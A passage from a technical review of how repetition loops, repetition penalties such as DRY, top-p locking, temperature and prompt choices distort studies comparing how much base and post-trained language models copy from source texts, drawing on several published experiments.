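| Frequency penalty, α = 0.5 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 0.967 |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.986 |
| Random changes at DRY's rate | 12.1% | 6.9% | 0.957 |
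| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 0.975 |

DRY roughly halved the continuation of earlier spans. Random changes to the logits at the same rate had almost no effect, so DRY's matching must be responsible. The paper gives n = 4 as the setting for n-gram blocking, but that should have made the first n-gram blocking figure zero as well. A longer n would fit the results better.

DRY also did less damage to other abilities. On GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 92.1% without intervention, 92.0% with DRY, 88.4% with a repetition penalty and 81.2% with n-gram blocking. Human judges comparing answers from Qwen2.5-7B preferred the formatting with DRY in 64% of cases and the formatting with a repetition penalty of 1.15 in 8%. Some wrote that the penalty had broken bulleted lists.

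### Less repetition on a copying task

Two of the nine kinds of prompts called for repetition. Twenty prompts required repeats, such as refrains and labels, and twenty asked for an exact copy or quotation. These counts include prompts used only for tuning. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY cut the continuation rate by about half on the necessary-repetition prompts and also reduced it on the exact-copy prompts. They interpret the second reduction as DRY removing unwanted repetition.

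But on an exact-copy task, successful copying produces a high rate. If a model correctly reproduces a 50-token passage from its prompt, every token from the fifth onwards continues an earlier span of at least four tokens, which gives a rate of 92%. A lower rate could mean that the model copied the passage and then didn't loop on it, or that it failed to copy the passage. Only a measure of copying accuracy could distinguish between these possibilities, and Weidmann and colleagues report none for these prompts.

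The formula suggests that failed copying is at least part of the explanation. After the model has copied eight tokens of a source sentence, the next correct token loses 23 points, so it would have to be about ten billion times as probable as the best alternative to stay ahead. Unless an interrupting token comes first, the model will almost certainly change a word, and matching then restarts from zero. A long quotation would then turn into short copied pieces separated by small changes.

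Such pieces would lower some copying scores more than others. A score that counts every shared word would hardly fall, one that requires five-word matches might fall moderately, and one that requires ten-word matches would probably be close to zero. DRY penalizes verbatim reuse of a source more specifically than the older rules do, though it may be better at preventing loops in ordinary chat. In these experiments, it checked only the last 1,024 tokens, so it could miss parts of a longer source.

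### When only the base model gets a penalty

A researcher may penalize only the base model because only that model loops. If the penalty covers the prompt, it discourages the base model from reusing the source throughout its output. The base model will then tend to copy less than it otherwise would, and the study may conclude that post-training made the model copy more.

A penalty that covers only generated text is less harmful, since the first use of a source word is not penalized. But common words and names soon appear in the output and become harder to use in later quotations, so the distortion grows as the text gets longer. The total effect on a copying score can still go either way, because the penalty may also break a loop on a copied sentence and remove many matching tokens that were not new quotations.

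### When both models get the same θ

Using the same θ for both models removes the most obvious imbalance, but the penalty can still affect them differently if one is more certain of its choices. The chat version of Llama 2 was more certain than the base version. Suppose that a base model gives the next word of the source a probability of 60% and an unseen synonym 40%, while the chat model gives them 95% and 5%. The gap between the two words' logits is 0.41 for the base model and 2.94 for the chat model. Without a penalty, both models copy the word under greedy decoding.

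| Logit of the source word | θ | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in both models | 1.0 | copies | copies |
| 20 in both models | 1.1 | uses the synonym | copies |
| 20 in both models | 1.2 | uses the synonym | uses the synonym |
| 2 in the base model, 20 in the chat model | 1.2 | copies | uses the synonym |

When the zero points are equal, θ = 1.1 makes the base model seem less inclined to copy, while θ = 1.2 removes the difference. When the zero points differ, θ = 1.2 makes the chat model seem less inclined to copy. The numbers are invented, but they fit the penalty's formula and lie within the range of logits that Hollows measured. A researcher who applies the same θ to both models therefore can't assume that it distorts the comparison in a known direction.

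The effect of a presence penalty would not depend on the zero point, but it would still depend on the model's confidence. If the penalty applied to tokens in the source text, α = 1 would also make the base model switch to the synonym while the chat model kept copying.

Running both models without a penalty avoids these distortions but leaves the loops in the output. As a compromise, vLLM has an option that ends the output once a pattern has repeated a chosen number of times, without changing any token probabilities before that point. The first few repeats remain, and the base model's outputs will be shorter, so the scoring still has to account for both.

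## Loops in post-trained models at low temperature

In comparisons by Ivgi et al. and Li et al., base models usually repeated themselves more than their tuned versions. But post-trained models can also loop heavily at low temperature. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text, and that the documentation for Qwen3 advises against greedy decoding. A researcher who decodes greedily to make a comparison repeatable is using these models in a way their developers discourage.

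### Reasoning models on competition problems

A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty.

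| Model | Responses with a loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 43% / 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

These rates depend on a strict criterion, a 30-token run that occurs at least 20 times. With a 10-token run and 10 occurrences, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read the additional responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula that the solution had good reason to repeat.

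Within each family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled: their developers trained them to imitate text from a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a main cause of loops.

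Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of responses to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more on easier problems, because they often solved a problem, presented the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences about presenting it.

Looping declined in all nine models as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. But the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, which suggests that raising the temperature didn't fix the cause of the loops.

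### How errors in learning produce loops

To study the cause of looping under controlled conditions, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial mazes. In each maze, the start leads to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. Each step in the training examples has a 70% chance of moving towards the goal and a 30% chance of returning to the start.

Returning to the start is easy to learn, but choosing the right path is hard because the model must work out from a list of connections where each path ends. With greedy decoding, a perfect learner would take the correct path immediately, since that path has a 70% probability. A model that can't tell the five paths apart does best in training by dividing the 70% equally, which gives each path 14%. Returning to the start keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable step, so greedy decoding goes back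 every time.

The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, whereas choosing a path at random would reach it in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned to choose correctly and didn't loop. Pipis and colleagues call the mechanism behind the looping "risk aversion". In a mathematical argument, the easy step might be to restate a known fact.

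Quoting could work in a similar way. Suppose that a model gives the next word of a source sentence a probability of 30% and each of five synonyms 14%. Greedy decoding then always copies the source, although the model gives a 70% probability to other words. If post-training concentrated that 70% on one preferred synonym, the copying would stop. This is an inference from the maze experiment, which didn't test quotation.

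The second mechanism is a persistent bias toward some of several equally likely options, and it doesn't require a hard choice. In another version of the maze, the training examples choose among the five paths at random and return to the start after a wrong choice. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability, but the trained model gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, and the same path ranked first in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of cases. Greedy decoding never chose that path, so the model wasn't only reinforcing its previous choices. It kept returning to the same few paths and reached the goal in 44% of the mazes.

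A higher temperature almost completely fixed the second problem. At the positive temperatures tested, the model reached the goal in about 99% of the mazes, and at a temperature of 1 its routes were about as long as those in the training data. The best test of the first problem is a version whose training examples sometimes tried wrong paths. Sampling at a temperature of 1 ended the loops, but the model still couldn't reliably pick the right path. It reached the goal in 72% of these mazes, and its routes averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

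(These figures come from a corrected version of the study. A reader had found an error in how the training code handled padding, and Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. Their main conclusions didn't change.)

A real model also showed some signs of risk aversion. A solution by OpenThinker3-1.5B was cut off just before its final loop, and the student and the teacher each continued it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's, though this was for only one problem. On another problem, the teacher also got stuck when continuing a student's text that already contained many repeats, so the text in the context can cause a loop in a model that otherwise rarely loops.

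### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Pipis and colleagues didn't test base models, but *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested three alongside their post-trained versions. Its 700 test problems were designed to provoke loops and included high-precision division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. All the models in the table below had the same decoding settings.

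| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 13.5% | 2.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, post-trained | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

All three post-trained models looped more than their base versions, but the totals are misleading about prose because they include loops of digits. Those are weak evidence of failure, since the decimal form of many fractions repeats. Loops of sentences became more common in the two Qwen3 reasoning models and disappeared in Gemma, an ordinary chat model, so the kind of post-training seems to matter. On two sets of ordinary exam questions, none of the six models looped in more than 3.3% of cases.

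*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment closer to writing from a source text, in which Qwen3-8B wrote long reviews of 200 stories. The model looped on 14.5% of the stories under greedy decoding and 4.5% at a temperature of 1. When the study's reasoning models looped, they typically did so in the reasoning before the review and repeated a meaning rather than exact words. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* similarly describes a reasoning model that kept returning to earlier states at low temperature but never ended in an exact loop. A program that looks only for identical spans would miss such cases, and a researcher who scores only the finished review might have nothing to score because the model never got past its reasoning.

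How often these models loop also depends on the type of text. Chen and Wang, in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran several instruction-tuned models at their developers' recommended settings, which included a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95. On prose prompts, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its outputs. On prompts for structured text, such as tables, lists, records and dialogue, the rates were 21% and 16%, respectively. Three other models looped in 1%, 25% and 34% of their structured outputs. A study that uses essay prompts may therefore find few loops in a model that would loop often when writing an interview or a list of facts.

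### The chance that a loop survives

Chen and Wang were mainly interested in what happens after a loop has started. As long as the model stays in the loop, the context at every step is known in advance: the original text, some complete copies of the looped span and the beginning of the next copy. Teacher forcing can therefore show the probability of each next token without waiting for the model to loop. Let q_1 to q_L be the probabilities that the decoding method gives to the L tokens of the span. The chance of one more complete copy is their product:

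P(one more copy) = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_L

The chance of ten more copies is the product of ten such numbers, one for each copy.

If every token in a 20-token loop has a probability of 0.99, sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1 gives an 82% chance of another copy (0.99 to the power of 20) and a 13% chance of ten more (0.99 to the power of 200). These figures hold only if the probabilities stay constant. In a real loop, the probabilities usually rise with each repeat because of self-reinforcement, which makes the loop more persistent.

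Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 changes the result completely. Each looped token is then the only candidate left, so the loop survives ten more copies, or a thousand, with certainty. Chen and Wang call such a loop locked. They proved when a position in the loop has no exit:

| Decoding method | The position is locked if |
|---|---|
| Greedy | the looped token is the most probable one |
| Top-p, with p above 0.5 | the looped token's probability is at least p |
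| Sampling from all tokens at any positive temperature | never |

The loop can continue forever only if every position is locked in every later copy, because a single uncertain word gives the model a chance to leave it. Chen and Wang checked the top-p condition at about 160,000 positions in each of four models, and it was correct every time.

Lowering the temperature makes locking easier if the software applies the temperature before top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, a token reaches the 90% threshold if its original probability was at least 0.823. To see why, suppose there is only one rival. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the original odds to the power of 1/0.7, so they only had to be 9 to the power of 0.7, or about 4.7 to 1. That corresponds to a probability of 0.823. At a temperature of 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.75. (If several rivals share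 the remaining probability, a token can lock at an even lower value.)

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that Hugging Face's library and vLLM apply the temperature as the first step, while llama.cpp applies it last by default. With that default, the threshold in llama.cpp stays at 0.9 at any temperature.

### How often loops lock

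Chen and Wang measured locking in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated Wikipedia sentences and some handwritten lines and code up to 200 times in the context. They counted a repeated span, or unit, as locked if the model had no exit during the last ten repeats. No units locked with sampling from all tokens, but 71% to 100% locked with top-p sampling at p = 0.9, depending on the model.

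These percentages describe loops that Chen and Wang had already forced to continue for a long time. They also calculated the chance that a loop starting from only three copies in the context would get that far without being forced. The table shows both results for eight of the models.

| Model | Locked, p = 0.9 | Locked, p = 0.9 and temperature 0.7 | Chance of reaching the last repeat from three copies, p = 0.9 |
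|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 89% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 35% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 100% | 70% |

Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B have similar values in the first column because almost every loop eventually locks in both. But a loop in Gemma nearly always ends before it locks, while one in Qwen3-8B usually continues. DeepSeek's distilled model and Qwen2.5-7B differ by a factor of several hundred, although both are post-trained Qwen models of about the same size. The distilled model isn't safe from loops in general, however. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, a model of the same name looped in about half of its greedy responses to the AIME problems.

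A loop can also fill an output without locking. At a temperature of 0.6 and without discarding any tokens, Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 40. With the recommended settings, which discard tokens, the numbers were 59 and 54. At a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens, they fell to 24 and zero. The low temperature therefore caused most of these loops, and removing top-p alone would have helped little.

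In the 20-token example, if the only alternative to each looped token has a probability of 1%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers that probability to about 0.05%. The loop then has a 91% chance of continuing for ten more copies and a 24% chance of lasting 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the chance of ten more copies is 13%.

### Penalties that leave a loop locked

A penalty of fixed size can raise the probability at which a position locks, but a position with a high enough probability stays locked. Under top-p with p = 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 leaves every position locked where the looped token's original probability is at least 0.961. With a penalty of 3, the same holds from 0.9945 upwards. Positions can also lock at lower probabilities, because the penalty may weaken the rival tokens too. After 200 repeats, the typical looped token in Chen and Wang's models had a probability above 0.997.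 In ten of the eleven models, between 77% and 100% of the units stayed locked under a presence penalty of 1. A repetition penalty of 1.1 on the last 64 tokens left 31% to 99% locked in those models. (The exception was Gemma-2-2B, where both penalties unlocked most units.)

A frequency penalty over the whole context grows with every repeat, and it left no unit locked at the end. But it also builds up on words that a text needs to repeat. At a strength of only 0.1, it reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

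DRY penalizes the continuation of earlier spans. Its penalty grows much faster on most text but is limited on short lines, because matching restarts at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. The longest stretch between two such marks therefore sets the maximum penalty, which with the usual settings is 4.3 for six tokens, 7.5 for seven and 13.1 for eight. Chen and Wang inserted colons into sentences at regular intervals and found that DRY left 61% of the locked units locked when the colons were six tokens apart, but only 0.2% when they were eight apart. When six models generated text freely with DRY, all 199 remaining loops had stretches of at most seven tokens. Short lines of quoted dialogue are a typical case.

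Weidmann and colleagues found less repetition with DRY on prompts that asked for exact copies, but they couldn't tell whether the models had failed to copy. Chen and Wang measured copying success by giving two models twelve tasks that required several exact copies of a text from the prompt. With DRY, the success rate fell from 95% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% for Qwen3-4B. In other tasks, the models had to copy a note of more than 25 tokens into every record. Both models scored zero on these tasks with DRY, and they inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the penalty. DRY thus prevents exact copying as well as loops, at least when the task requires several copies. Chen and Wang didn't test tasks that require only one quotation from a long article.

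They also propose a penalty that depends on how many times a continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation. When they added it to DRY, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero in 1,800 structured outputs. Adding it didn't restore the ability to copy, but replacing DRY's own penalty with it recovered about half of the lost successes on a larger set of copying tasks.

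### Equal settings, unequal exposure

Under the same decoding settings, one model can stay in a loop while another gets out. Suppose that a chat model and its base version have both begun to repeat a 20-token sentence from the source text. Nineteen of the tokens are almost certain in both models. The chat model gives the remaining token a probability of 92% and the base model gives it 85%, with only one alternative token in each case. The numbers are invented, but the results follow from Chen and Wang's formulas.

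| Setting | Chat model: chance of ten more copies | Base model: chance of ten more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 43% | 20% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 100% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.7, applied after top-p | 100% | 45% |
| Temperature 0.7, applied before top-p | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the chat model fills the rest of its output with a copied sentence, while the base model will probably move on. A copying score would suggest that post-training had greatly increased copying, although the models differ by only seven percentage points in the probability of one word. The third and fourth rows have the same temperature and p, but switching to a program that applies the steps in a different order makes the base model get stuck in the loop too.

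The example covers only loops that have already started. A base model may have more loops in total if it starts them more often, and the chance of starting one can't be calculated from these formulas. Chen and Wang's measurements show that instruction-tuned models differ greatly in how easily they leave a loop, but they didn't include base versions. The effect of post-training on the chance of starting a loop is therefore unknown for a given pair of models, and a researcher would have to measure loop rates in both under the study's settings.

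Both models should also run at the same numerical precision. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models with two-bit weights, which save memory but make the models less accurate. At this precision, Qwen3-32B looped in 28.8% of its responses under greedy decoding and 18.0% at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-8B looped or reached the length limit almost every time at both settings.

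Raising the temperature for both models helps them escape more loops, but only within a limited range. Roush and colleagues found that when temperature was applied before top-p with p = 0.9, top-p kept a median of two tokens per step at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. At the higher setting, the models wrote nonsense from the first paragraph. Such text would contain few loops and hardly any long matches with a source, so its low copying score would not show whether the model can paraphrase.

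## Prompts and decoding settings in published comparisons

Published comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions differ widely in the prompts and decoding settings they use for each model. The studies below scored answer quality, style or resemblance to human text. None measured reuse of a source text, but each made a choice that could distort such a measurement.

### Three worked examples in place of tuning

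In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how much post-training changes a model. They had the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding, then checked how the base version ranked each token the chat version chose. The base version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The differences mostly concerned stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and were largest near the start of an answer.

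In this test, the base model only read the chat model's text, so it could not loop, and the high agreement doesn't show what it would write on its own. If the 77.7% agreement applied independently at each position, the two models would choose the same ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models without any tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a set of rules and three worked examples before the user's question. Each example answer acknowledges the question, lists the details and ends with a friendly summary. Without such help, base models often repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering. Repeating the question is verbatim copying from the prompt, but it results from the prompt's format and shows little about how a model treats a source article.

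Lin and colleagues found that, on their own test set, strong base models with URIAL could match or beat tuned models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, an established set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the first-turn scores.

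| Model | Base version with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 |

The first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, were the only ones whose base version came out ahead.

### What the decoding settings contributed

Zhao and colleagues noticed that URIAL's scores came from decoding with temperature 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, settings the original paper hadn't explicitly discussed. MT-Bench's defaults have no repetition penalty and vary the temperature by question topic. The description of the comparison in the table doesn't give the tuned models' settings. If those models ran with the MT-Bench defaults, the two sides differed in temperature and repetition penalty as well as in training and prompt.

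To find out how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues kept the penalty at 1.15 and varied temperature and top-p for three versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2: the base model alone, the base model with URIAL, and the tuned model. At URIAL's settings, the base model scored 6.61 alone and 7.00 with URIAL, so the rules and examples added only 0.39 points. Later runs at the same settings gave slightly different scores because GPT-4's grades fluctuate. In those runs, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with URIAL.

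Temperature had the largest effect on the base model without URIAL. With URIAL, its scores stayed nearly the same except at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 1, where sampling can pick very unlikely tokens. The tuned model scored about the same at every setting. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test without a penalty and with Llama-3.1-8B, and again found that the settings mattered most for the base model and hardly at all for the tuned one.

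This fits the earlier finding that the chat version of Llama 2 concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. But a copying score can change even when the quality score doesn't. If the penalty makes a tuned model replace half of a quoted sentence with synonyms, a judge may give the answer the same grade, while the count of five-word matches could fall to zero.

In a study of source reuse, URIAL's repetition penalty would make the base model less likely to use the source's words, because the usual programs also apply the penalty to words in the prompt. The three examples in the prompt would extend the penalty to every additional word they contain.

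### The same model at two temperatures

The next comparison varied only temperature and prompts and did not involve penalties. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) aimed to build a collection of machine-written texts that linguists could compare with human ones. They cut each of 500 British texts after its first 500 words, had a range of models continue it, and kept the remaining human text, about 1,500 words, for comparison. They did the same with 676 Czech texts. They ran most models at both temperatures 0 and 1.

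In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the same researchers scored how closely the continuations kept to the style of the originals. They placed each text on six scales, such as narrative versus non-narrative. On each scale, they averaged the difference between the human and machine continuations and divided it by the standard error of the shift between the two parts of the human texts. The overall score combines the six results:

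B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

A lower B means a closer match. A model that is off by 3 on one scale, 4 on another and 0 on the rest has a B of 5.

GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, in which it continues a text, scored very well at imitating human style in English at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it came second to last among about 30 combinations of model and settings. A study that tested only one of these temperatures would have ranked the model very differently from a study that tested only the other.

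Looping may explain GPT-3.5's poor English result. A text that repeats one sentence takes on the style of that sentence, so a looped question addressed to "you" would make an essay look extremely conversational. Milička and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 loop in Czech at temperature 0, but the only model they name as prone to looping sentences in English is davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. The Czech National Corpus, which hosts the collection, also says davinci-002 constantly repeats identical sentences at temperature 0. The cause of GPT-3.5's result therefore remains uncertain.

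gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct isn't a base model either, although Milička and colleagues sometimes group it with the base models. It had undergone instruction tuning. The result is a reason for caution about temperature, because it shows that a tuned model can also be sensitive to temperature when it has no instructions to follow, but it isn't evidence about post-training.

For the two true base models, davinci-002 and Llama-3.1-405B, the published English collection contains only texts generated at a temperature of 1. Llama's base version had the best overall score, and Milička and colleagues concluded that base models often imitate style better than tuned ones. They also found no systematic effect of temperature, because a model's texts at the two settings were usually similar. But those pairs of texts came from tuned models, so the finding does not cover true base models, where one would expect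 the largest effect. A copying study that left out the base model's greedy outputs would avoid most loops, but its result would apply only to sampling.

A loop in one text can also distort statistics for a whole collection. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a tuned model from Google, got stuck repeating the word for "against" in one Czech text. As a result, the sequence "against against against against" occurred 1,017 times, making it the seventh most common four-word sequence in a collection of more than 21 million tokens.

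### What a system prompt can change

The base models and the completion model received only the human text. The tuned models also received a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) that asked them to continue the text in the same style for at least five thousand words. Without it, they tended to summarize or analyse the text instead of continuing it.

The request probably affected length, and apparently reversed the pattern in the earlier comparisons, where the base model usually wrote too much because it rarely produced an end token. At a temperature of 1, the base version of Llama-3.1-405B averaged about 900 words per text and the tuned version about 1,660.

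Milička and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt on style. They ran the chat version of GPT-3.5-turbo once with the short request and once with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt, followed by an instruction to continue. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. Changing the prompt altered the style more than changing the model did. If the same is true of copying, then when a study gives two models different prompts, the difference it finds between them could come mostly from the prompts.

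Milička and colleagues first placed the request to continue before the human text, but they got about half as much text as they wanted and many refusals, so they moved the request to the end.

### A different prompt for each model

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the base and tuned models different prompts. They argue that base models write poorly or copy boilerplate when given chat instructions, while tuned models add phrases such as "Sure! Here is" when given raw text to continue. Using either prompt for both would put one model at a disadvantage.

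They built each pair of prompts from the same human document. The table shows three of their five kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Base model's prompt | Post-trained model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | A line introducing an academic essay, then about 100 tokens of the original | A request for an essay on the topic, plus the opening words |
| News | About 75 tokens of the article | A request for an article based on a journalist's summary, plus the opening words |
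| Scientific abstract | The label "Abstract:", then about 80 tokens of the original | A request for an abstract for a paper with the original title, plus the opening words |

The opening words are the first 50 tokens of the same document, and the post-trained model must begin its answer with them. Anand and colleagues removed these tokens before scoring.

Anand and colleagues kept the decoding settings identical, with a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95, a limit of 400 new tokens and no repetition penalty. Holtzman and colleagues had found loops in well under 1% of GPT-2's texts at almost the same top-p, so loops were probably rare here too. Anand and colleagues also discarded outputs whose length differed from the human continuation by more than 20%.

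In one test that resembles a copying score, they computed the share of words inside runs of at least ten words that also occur in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, human writing had the highest share, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The matches are with text from the web at large and could be common phrases or recited passages, so this doesn't show that post-training reduces copying from a prompt.

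In their other test, AI-text detectors classified the outputs. One of them, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. For this test, Anand and colleagues filtered degenerate text out of the base outputs and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rank them so that they could use a sound one. This made the test harder to pass, since broken base texts couldn't account for the difference.

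The same filter could bias a copying study. A judge used to filter out degenerate text may also reject outputs that reproduce long stretches of the source without looping. Suppose that 30 of 100 base model outputs copy 60% of their words from the source and the other 70 copy 10%, for an average of 25%. If the judge rejects half of the heavy copiers, the average drops to 19%. A chat model whose unfiltered outputs copy 20% on average would then wrongly appear to copy more than the base model.

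### What the different prompts leave open

The prompts also differ in what a model could copy. For a news article, the base model's prompt contains 75 tokens of the original, while the post-trained model's prompt contains 50 tokens and a journalist-written summary. If a researcher scored each output against its own prompt, the two scores would measure copying from different texts.

The required opening also makes the post-trained model copy 50 tokens on request, which can distort the comparison. A program that removes the opening only when it matches exactly would leave it in the output if the model changed a comma. In a 400-token output, the opening left in could add up to 12 percentage points to the copying score.

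Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt format may explain part of their result. To test this, they gave three post-trained models the base model's raw-text prompt. The detection rate was still higher than the base model's by 50.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B, so post-training seems to affect style independently of the prompt. But the increase varied widely across the three models, and the raw-text prompt made the post-trained models write noticeably worse, which is the problem the separate prompts were meant to avoid.

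In a harder case, the choice of prompt could reverse a copying study's result. The copying scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text to continue | 25% | 30% |
| Chat instruction | 40% | 20% |

When the base model continues a raw text and the chat model is instructed to write an essay, post-training seems to reduce copying from 25% to 20%. When both models continue a raw text, post-training seems to increase copying from 25% to 30%. When both get the instruction, the base model appears to copy twice as much as the chat model, perhaps because it repeats the article instead of writing the essay.

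Giving both models the same prompt keeps the task the same but may test one of them on a format it handles badly, while giving each model its own prompt avoids that problem but adds a second difference between them. Testing both models with both prompts takes twice as many runs as a single comparison, but it at least shows whether the direction of the result depends on the prompt. If it does, a researcher can't attribute the gap between the models to post-training alone.

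### When a base model copies the examples

Worked examples partly resolve this dilemma, because they can show a base model what to do in the form of ordinary text to continue. HELMET, a 2024 benchmark for models that read long texts, includes examples in its prompts so that it can evaluate base models. In a copying study, however, the examples give the model a third text to copy from, besides the source and its own output.

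Zhao and colleagues showed how strongly base models depend on the content of their examples by changing the questions and answers in the prompt and recording the first-turn MT-Bench score. They didn't measure copying.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
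| Three questions, each with the answer to another | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Six questions, each with the answer to another | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Six questions with the correct answers | 7.43 | 7.81 |

The answers alone helped almost as much as complete examples, so the models evidently took the style of a good answer from them. Questions alone made the models do worse than they did with no examples, possibly because the models continued the list with more questions. With six mismatched pairs, Llama's score fell to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Llama may have learned from the examples to answer a different question from the one it was asked, or it may have reproduced one of the example answers, and the grades are not enough to tell which.

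If a model copies sentences from the examples in its prompt, a program that compares the output only with the source counts them as the model's own words, which lowers the copying score. The same sentences raise the score if the program compares the output with the whole prompt. A loop on a sentence from an example would magnify either error.

The examples in a prompt also show the model how closely to follow a source. If every example essay quotes its article at length, a base model will probably do the same, and the study will partly measure the habits of whoever wrote the examples. The chat model may respond less to the examples because its training has already given it a style. A researcher can test for this by running the base model with two sets of examples, one that quotes heavily and one that only paraphrases. If the two copying scores differ by as much as the base and chat models'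 scores do, the choice of examples could account for the whole gap between the models.

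## What copying scores count, and how to take loops out of them

How much a loop affects a copying score depends on the scoring formula. A score that divides matching words by the length of the output counts every repeat of a copied sentence, while one that divides by the length of the source can count the sentence only once. The effect also depends on whether the program looks for matches in the source, the training data or the model's own earlier output.

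### Recitation tests with a fixed target

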